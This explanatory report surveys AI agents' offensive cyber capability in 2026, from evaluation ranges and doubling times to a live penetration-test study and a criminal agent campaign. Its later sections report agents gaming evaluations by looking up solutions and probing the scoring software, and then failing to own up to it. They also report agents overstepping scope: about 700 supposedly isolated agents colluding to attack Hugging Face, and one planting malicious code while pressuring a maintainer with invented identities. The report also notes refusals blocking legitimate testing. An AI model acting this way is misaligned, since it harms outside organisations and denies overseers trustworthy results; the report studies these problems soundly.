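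Decoys may lose their effectiveness faster. Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset", because each trick becomes easier to recognise once it is published. In tests they cite, Rouxii, an agent designed to look for decoys, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt included clues about them and in 19 per cent when it didn't. AgentSnare's adaptive decoy was more effective. Rouxii, running on GPT-5.4, still spent 40 per cent of its tool calls on the decoy and broke into none of the 15 applications, although it had broken into only three without any defence.

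No published study seems to have tracked the same signatures across several generations of models, so it's hard to say how often defenders would need to update them. Old signatures can also keep producing alerts after they have become much less informative. Sophos's PowerShell rule still matched the pattern it was written for, but some of the matching commands now came from coding agents working for their users.

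## How has capability changed across model generations?

Agents became much better at attacking undefended networks during 2026. On one simulated company network, the best model in February averaged 16 of 32 steps, and by July the leading models averaged 28.5. Larger token budgets can't explain this rise, and cheating probably doesn't, though it is harder to rule out. Very little comparable data exists for monitored hosts, and the one relevant score available for two successive models barely changed.

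### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, even when one organisation runs them all. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level security tasks. Within weeks, in its evaluation of GPT-5.5, AISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The set of tasks had probably changed. Comparing model generations therefore requires a test that stays the same.

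The best such test for networks is The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with no credentials on a network of about 20 hosts and must steal credentials, move between hosts and reach a protected database. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
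|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The last row comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

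The two versions of Mythos Preview are *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved at different points in its development. The later one did better, but ten runs each are too few to be sure of the size of the difference. Two models with the same 45 per cent chance of finishing a run would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's change from 2 to 3.

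The step counts are better evidence. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten April runs, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. The other seven averaged fewer than 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of the gain apparently came from runs that got past a difficult point in the middle and then finished.

Cooling Tower, AISI's other range from this period, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so. Because the later checkpoint improved on both ranges, its gains on The Last Ones are less likely to be specific to that range.

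The best models now have little room left to improve on The Last Ones, so newer models are compared on Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute reported in December that the two Astra models took over Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because these results are all or nothing, they can't show how large the gap between the models is.

### What a time horizon measures

Once models solve every task at one level of difficulty, their score at that level can't show further progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level security tasks 50 per cent of the time in 2025, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. By February 2026, every leading model had solved all of AISI's basic tasks.

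A *time horizon* gets around this by putting tasks of all difficulties on one scale, the time a human expert would need. The method comes from METR, which developed it for general software tasks. It has four stages:

1. Evaluators time experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate how long it would take.
2. The model attempts every task several times.
3. Evaluators fit a curve that describes how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
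4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

The usual curve is logistic. If *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls, the chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives a horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*β*). With *β* = 1, each doubling in task length halves the odds of success, so the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. Two studies that use different success rates can therefore report very different horizons for the same model even when their findings are consistent.

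AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human 16 minutes. The model was limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, which are self-contained puzzles in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Even then, the time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how hard a model will find it.

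Evaluators estimate the *doubling time* by plotting the horizon of the best model at each date and fitting an exponential curve. A horizon that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year.

### Doubling times from five to ten months

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in late 2024.

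Other estimates for recent years are close to AISI's February figure. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of five benchmarks that found a doubling time of about 5 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts.

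| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The last row is AISI's own calculation from METR's data. It covers a broader skill than security, so it provides only indirect support.

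Progress seems to have sped up, since Lyptus's data give a much shorter doubling time when the fit starts in 2024. But the exact rate depends heavily on which models the fit includes. When AISI left one model at a time out of its February estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

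Errors in the human times distort the estimated doubling time only if they grow or shrink with task length. If experts could do every task in half the estimated time, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. AISI's data are weakest on whether the errors vary with task length. The institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those.

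The newest models also solve nearly all the long tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Because these models hardly ever fail, there is almost no data for fitting the point where success starts to drop, so the upper limits on their horizons are very uncertain.

In AISI's latest analysis, from July 2026, the trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5 months. The larger token budget raised the best current model's horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours.

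AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, so a company that relies on an agent for one narrow job can't assume that the next model will do it better.

The institute doesn't seem to have announced a newer doubling time since July, so no published rate covers the Astra models. Combining horizons from separate studies would not give a reliable one. Peters found a 50 per cent horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus found about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released around February 2026. Together, those figures would imply a doubling about every seven weeks, but most of that apparent speed probably comes from differences in method, since Peters gave each model only one attempt per task.

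### FrontierCyber: 34 challenges, then 86

In a more recent comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges (15 per cent) in Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent) on the same version. The challenges use current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws, and each gives the model a security goal that software can check.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
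|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but its predictions didn't match the results very well. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard groups, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. So the rise on easy challenges doesn't necessarily mean that Astra improved mainly at simple work. The zeros in the last row are more informative, because they show that both models failed completely on some targets.

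Several of Astra's successes relied on *zero-days*, flaws that the product's developers did not yet know about. In one case, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run its own code on the server. In another, it did the same in a common browser's script engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

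Astra also did better on Irregular's ten longer attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 59 per cent compared with Sol's 27 per cent. It succeeded at least once on nine of them.

Irregular carried out this evaluation with OpenAI, so it is not fully independent. OpenAI could use a high score to advertise the model, but it would also have to add safeguards. OpenAI had rated Sol's security capability "High" and could not rule out "Critical", its top category, for Astra. A "Critical" model can, without human help, either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. AISI is a government body and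 designed Zero Energy itself, so its agreement on the direction of change makes Irregular's result more credible.

### Open-weight models four to seven months behind

Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, ban users or withdraw it, and users can usually remove its refusals. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, attackers can get the same capability without the closed model's safeguards.

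AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model with the closest score. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In a separate assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's security skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6.

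The longer lag on The Last Ones fits the idea that long attacks expose weaknesses that short tasks don't. GLM matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The gap between the two kinds of test is even larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

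Open models were much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, although extra runs help little if they all stall at the same step.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI's estimate doesn't cover it because the institute was waiting for the company to release the model's weights. In the joint assessment, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished 1 run in 10. It averaged 11.5 steps fewer than the best US models, and UK AISI and CAISI describe it as significantly below them. It still got slightly further than Opus 4.6, which was only about five months older. The leading models had improved a great deal in between.

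K3 was further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser-engine flaws, it scored 32 per cent, compared with GLM's 24. But it never got the engine to run code that K3 supplied, whereas the most capable models did this on an average of 20 flaws. The lag in exploit writing may therefore be longer than 7 months. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

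### Could something else explain the rise?

The main trends appear even when the token budget is fixed, so larger budgets can't explain them. AISI measured its doubling times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it compared Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million. Raising the limit makes the trend steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

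Larger models do more computing per token, so runs with the same number of tokens can use different amounts of computing. Price is a rough way to compare them. Full runs with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cost about the same, but Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Opus 4.5 completed about as many as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11. Higher spending per run therefore doesn't explain the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

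**Better harnesses** are also an unlikely explanation for AISI's results. The institute deliberately uses a simple harness, which lowers scores but keeps them comparable. Codex's score on the XBOW web benchmark also rose by 25 points when only its model and spending limit changed. Harness changes are harder to rule out for the FrontierCyber result, because Irregular doesn't describe the harness or budget it used for each model. Even so, a harness would have had to improve a great deal in a few months to more than double the number of solved challenges.

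Looser safeguards might also raise scores, if older models refused tasks that newer ones attempted. For closed models, AISI avoids this problem by testing with the developers' security filters switched off.

**Leaked solutions** are a more serious possibility. AISI says that internet access was standard in its security testing, so an agent could have looked for answers online. CAISI searched records of its past evaluations and found models using the internet to cheat on coding and security benchmarks. Evaluators can catch these searches because they appear in the run's transcript, but a solution memorised in training leaves no such trace.

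AISI keeps its narrow tasks private, which makes memorisation less likely, but it has published a paper about its ranges that later models could have learned from. Leaked solutions may have inflated some scores on older tests, but they can't explain results on tests that had no solution to leak. On Zero Energy, the models had no internet access, and the designers hadn't planned a route for them to find. Similarly, no model could have memorised a published exploit for a zero-day that nobody had reported.

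RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that took advantage of progress a different model had already made on the same system. If evaluators don't fully reset a target between runs, the later model could look more capable than it is.

### Cheating in AISI's evaluations

AISI defines cheating as an agent pursuing its goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking the task's rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found attempts to cheat by every model and in every security evaluation it examined. CyberScoop reported that the five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

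AISI used a language model to read each run's reasoning and actions and flag suspected cheating. Its researchers refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. The monitor may still miss cases, so the cheating rates are minimums. Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

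In one run, a mistake in AISI's setup made the task impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which triggered a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Many never mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

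Cheating could explain the rise across generations only if it succeeded, escaped notice and became more effective in newer models. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt it more often. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. This is fairly good evidence that obvious cheating didn't create the trend. However, the monitor and the reviewers may both have missed subtler cheating, and a more capable model may be better at finding shortcuts that nobody recognises as cheating.

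In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This test covered one behaviour and doesn't contradict the July finding, but it gives some reason to worry that the finding doesn't hold for Astra. Cheating can also spoil a comparison even when evaluators catch it. AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

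### Web tasks, networks and monitored hosts

It is hard to tell whether agents have improved equally against different targets, because percentage-point gains are not directly comparable across tests. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent halves the failures, while a rise from 50 to 55 per cent removes only a tenth of them. Comparing the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) is somewhat fairer. CAISI uses a similar scale for its own trend, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds.

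| Test | Older model | Newer model | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW web tasks, with Codex | GPT-5: 67.3% | GPT-5.5: 92.3% | 5.8 times |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% | 3.9 times |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 38% | 3.5 times |
| Irregular's isolated evasion tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% | GPT-6 Astra: 52% | 1.04 times |

Agents clearly improved on both web tasks and long attacks. The table doesn't show that they improved faster on the web, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out about eight months apart and the other two models only a few months apart.

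The web series also has little room left to show improvement, since Codex with GPT-5.5 fails only about 8 tasks in each pass. Many public security tests have the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models master in months. Business logic is the harder web problem, and AnonVul could become a useful series for tracking progress on it. So far it has only one round of tests, from October 2026, and a small follow-up in which OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by Astra.

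The flat evasion score is only weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular has only 22 isolated challenges across three subjects, so the evasion score is based on few tasks and could miss a moderate improvement. An isolated evasion task also doesn't reproduce a monitored network, where an agent can lose an account and have to continue without it.

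It is hard to find a test of whole attacks on monitored hosts that has been repeated with successive models. *NodeZero*'s trials against Microsoft Defender covered one product in one laboratory, and the experiments with defending agents used one attacking model. The *AgentCyberRange* benchmark (June 2026) covers web applications, internal networks and host defences together. Its agents exploited real web flaws, made some progress inside networks and got past some host defences. Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long attacks after the initial break-in and left warning signs when defences were active. These results cover only the models available at the time, but the benchmark is open, so other researchers could run newer models on the same targets.

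Evaluators comparing successive models would have to decide whether to freeze the defensive software or let it update. Commercial endpoint software changes constantly, and Defender's automatic containment may have changed within days during the NodeZero trials. If evaluators freeze the software, the comparison is fair, but it tests agents against protection that companies no longer use. If they let it update, a flat score might mean that agents had stopped improving, or that agents and defences had improved at about the same rate.

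## Do test results carry over to live organisations?

Agents can find serious weaknesses in real organisations, and criminals already use them to break into company websites. Test scores are only a rough guide to how well an agent will do against a live organisation. In the most thorough published comparison of agents and professionals on a live network, GPT-5 finished last in one harness and seventh of 15 in another, although the two harnesses had scored almost the same on security puzzles.

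### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared ten professional testers with six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a harness they had built. (The six count CyAgent, a research harness, twice because it ran with two models.) The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 hosts, mostly Unix machines, in 12 sections, seven of them open to the internet. Every tester had an account with a student's permissions. Nobody had planted flaws, and the university already scanned for weaknesses every month and had strict patching rules.

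The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. Its supervising model keeps a task list and starts other agents for particular jobs, with fresh instructions for each. A separate triage step tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used five different models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents under them.

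The scoring rewarded difficult and serious findings. A tester earned *D* + *E* for exploiting a flaw but only *D* − 0.2*E* for confirming it existed, where *D* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and *E* is the difficulty of exploiting it. Each finding also earned 1 to 8 points for severity.

| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
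| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance, so these three found nothing.

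The mixed version of ARTEMIS would have done well under most scoring rules. It came second on severity alone, and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. The professional in fourth place had 13 valid findings and the highest severity total, but ranked lower overall because the flaws were easier to find and exploit. A system owner might well have preferred that professional's report. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests.

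The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but the best individual found only 13, and most of the weaknesses were each found by just one or two people. Most commercial tests last one to two weeks, so both the people and the agents would normally have had more time.

### Puzzle scores and live results

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6 per cent of the Cybench puzzles and CyAgent solved 45.9 per cent, a difference of about one task. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. Much of this gap is probably because ARTEMIS kept working for longer. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings hours later. An agent facing 8,000 hosts has to decide what to investigate and when to stop, which is harder than in a puzzle with one target and an obvious end.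 Codex with GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of the XBOW web tasks but produced only four valid findings on the university network.

The order of the models also changed. In CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 11 points on Cybench but finished slightly behind it on the live network. The version of ARTEMIS that relied mainly on Sonnet 4 also did far better than the GPT-5 version. Each had only one run, and five other models were supervising, so this is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was the better model for the job. But it suggests that a buyer shouldn't choose between models based on an 11-point gap in puzzle scores.

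### What ARTEMIS missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run code on Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device that lets an administrator control a computer's screen and keyboard from a browser. ARTEMIS worked from a command line and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. It searched online for known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to keep working on a promising machine to see what further access they could gain from it.

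ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals. Across both versions, 7 of its 22 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of their 71. It once reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned a code that normally means success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person with a browser would have noticed immediately. The triage step, which should have caught this mistake, missed it.

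Working from a command line sometimes helped ARTEMIS. Six professionals found a flaw in a system for managing Dell servers remotely, but none of them found the same flaw on an older server, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to connect. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server. ARTEMIS could also run up to eight agents in parallel to investigate several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

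Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could have found four of the flaws it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours on each, with five levels of hint. It found every flaw at least once and succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts. The researchers conclude that it had trouble recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them. In Koyalwar's tests on small web applications, agents usually attacked the right flaw but failed to complete the exploit. Both findings could be true, since the right flaw is much harder to notice among thousands of hosts. But ARTEMIS found one of the four, an SQL injection, only with the most detailed hint, and it had only one attempt at each flaw per hint level.

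### Eighteen dollars an hour, or fifty-nine

In their summary, Lin and colleagues write that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The agents compare somewhat better on cost per valid finding. If ARTEMIS spent money at an even rate, the ten hours that counted cost about $590 for the mixed version, or $66 per valid finding, and $182 for the GPT-5 version, or $30 per valid finding. At $60 an hour, the average professional would have cost $87 per valid finding, and the best one $46. However, the $60 rate is an average salary divided by working hours, and a testing firm would charge a client more. The agents' figures cover only model fees, not the researcher who watched each agent throughout or the time needed to weed out false reports.

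### Alarms that staff chose to ignore

The university's IT staff knew about the test, and one of them watched the network's logs while the agents worked. Staff approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. This was a sensible way to find weaknesses without disrupting a working network, but it means the study can't show whether ARTEMIS would have got past the university's defences. The university also required endpoint detection only on systems it rated as moderate or high risk.

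Active defences might have changed the ranking as well as the totals. An agent that follows eight leads at once probably sets off more alarms than one person working alone, so blocking could have hindered ARTEMIS more than it hindered the professionals. Zero Energy also had no active defender, so the university study is no more realistic in this respect.

### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Criminals face whatever defences a company has. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites of more than 100 companies and left almost all the work to agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign in early October. The hacker was using Cairn, an open-source system for running teams of agents, and had left its control panels open to anyone on the internet.

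Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that from 25 September to mid-October the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which is $50 per success, or roughly $4 per site tried.

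Some of the work was skilled. In one case, the agents found no flaws in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on its server.

The damage is less clear, because Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the break-in affected a separate site that held only product support information, and the farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins, but most of the listed victims didn't reply. The count of 100 therefore seems to come largely from the records of the hacker's agents, and agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen.

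Other criminals have run similar campaigns. Reuters reports that the security company Gambit documented a series of agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, with at least 600,000 credit card records stolen.

Fagerland's own report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), also describes many apparently legitimate penetration tests that were visible on open control panels. Such panels can show a client's weaknesses, account secrets and access keys. A test can therefore put its owner at risk even when the agent works correctly.

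### Why 8 per cent is not a solve rate

The hacker broke into about 100 of 1,200 sites, or roughly 8 per cent, whereas GPT-5.5 solved more than 90 per cent of the XBOW web tasks. The gap between these rates does not measure how agents' performance differs between tests and real websites.

Every XBOW task contains a flaw that an agent can exploit, but nobody knows how many of the 1,200 sites did, so the agents' performance on those sites can't be judged from their success rate alone. If a fifth of the sites had a flaw within the agents' reach, the agents succeeded on about 40 per cent of the sites where they could have. If nearly all the sites had one, the agents did very badly.

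The hacker didn't pick the sites at random either. In a typical task quoted in *Inside Cairn*, the targets are genuine shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, and software has already checked that they accept orders. The hacker mostly wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems, which is a different goal from retrieving a flag. Some attempts may still have been under way when Fagerland counted them, so the final rate could be higher. Human operators can also give Cairn's agents hints, although the hacker apparently did very little of the work.

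The campaigns that come to light are also a biased sample. Fagerland could watch this one because the hacker had failed to secure the control panels. More careful criminals may get better results, or avoid noisy attacks on a thousand sites at once.

A low success rate hardly matters to a hacker when each attempt costs $4, but a company that pays for a penetration test needs to know about its own weaknesses and gains nothing if the agent succeeds elsewhere.

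### What the UK's cyber agency has seen

In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than people, and they learned from failed attempts immediately. The NCSC also considers them noisy and easy to detect for now, and thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

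The Cairn campaign fits most of this description. Its agents worked cheaply on many sites, and Fagerland was impressed by their persistence and ingenuity rather than by a new type of attack. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, who expects more incidents because attackers can now find old weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

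Following good practice may be harder than the NCSC's assessment implies. The university in the ARTEMIS study scanned every month and enforced patching, yet ten people still found 49 weaknesses in a few days. A large organisation can do most things right and still leave one forgotten server exposed, and an agent is well suited to finding it because it can keep up a long, repetitive search.

The assessment may also become outdated quickly. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency calls the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. This is consistent with the November post, which described attacks on real organisations in which criminals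 mostly used cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The Astra models did original security research to get through Zero Energy. If criminals get models as good as these, their attacks may no longer be limited to familiar weaknesses.

### Refusals, monitoring and vetted access

Developers try to keep their strongest models away from criminals by limiting what the models will do and who can use them.

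A *refusal* stops a particular request: the model declines it because the developer trained it to, or a separate filter blocks it. Refusals depend on the harness as well as the model. Claude Code and MAPTA refused to test the university's network, but ARTEMIS ran on the same models without refusals, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to the harness and its instructions. Refusals also stop legitimate work, such as Koyalwar's tests with Anthropic's strongest models.

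*Monitoring* lets the developer detect misuse across many requests and close the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them using automated checks and its own investigators, then used what it learned to update its filters. The company also concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise their agents, not in technical skill. The Cairn hacker's short instructions are a good example. The number of bans doesn't show how many misusers Anthropic missed. Resellers also weaken this safeguard, because a banned user can buy access through someone else's account.

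Fagerland's findings don't show whether monitoring failed in the Cairn case. The hacker appeared to use DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. But Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did in the ATOBench experiment, so the hacker may not have used an Anthropic model.

Under *vetted access*, which OpenAI uses, the developer checks who a user is and why they want the model, then relaxes the refusals for that user and keeps monitoring. If it works, penetration testers can use nearly the full strength of the model while criminals cannot. But the developer must be able to tell testers from criminals, and vetted accounts are an obvious target for theft.

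### Tests with the safeguards off

AISI usually tests models with some or all of these safeguards disabled, because it wants to know what someone who got past them could do. Its results therefore don't show what an ordinary user would get. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused so many Cybench tasks that an ordinary user would have found it a very weak hacking tool. Estimating the danger from criminals requires knowing both what the model can do and how often criminals get past the safeguards. AISI's scores help with the first, but there's little public evidence on the second.

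The scores are a better guide to the results a vetted tester would get, and to those of open-weight models, whose users can avoid all of these limits. Limits on a closed model therefore protect the public only until open models catch up. AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which may be long enough for companies to fix many of the weaknesses that closed models find.

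### Agents that left the authorised scope

In July 2026, agents in two security evaluations attacked organisations that had not agreed to be tested. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, describes both as part of a series of such incidents that also includes one at Anthropic.

In the larger one, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

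The other incident happened at AISI, which ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs (8 per cent) an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, puts the total at 19 actions and reports that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were involved. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI later identified the model in this supply-chain case as Mythos 5.

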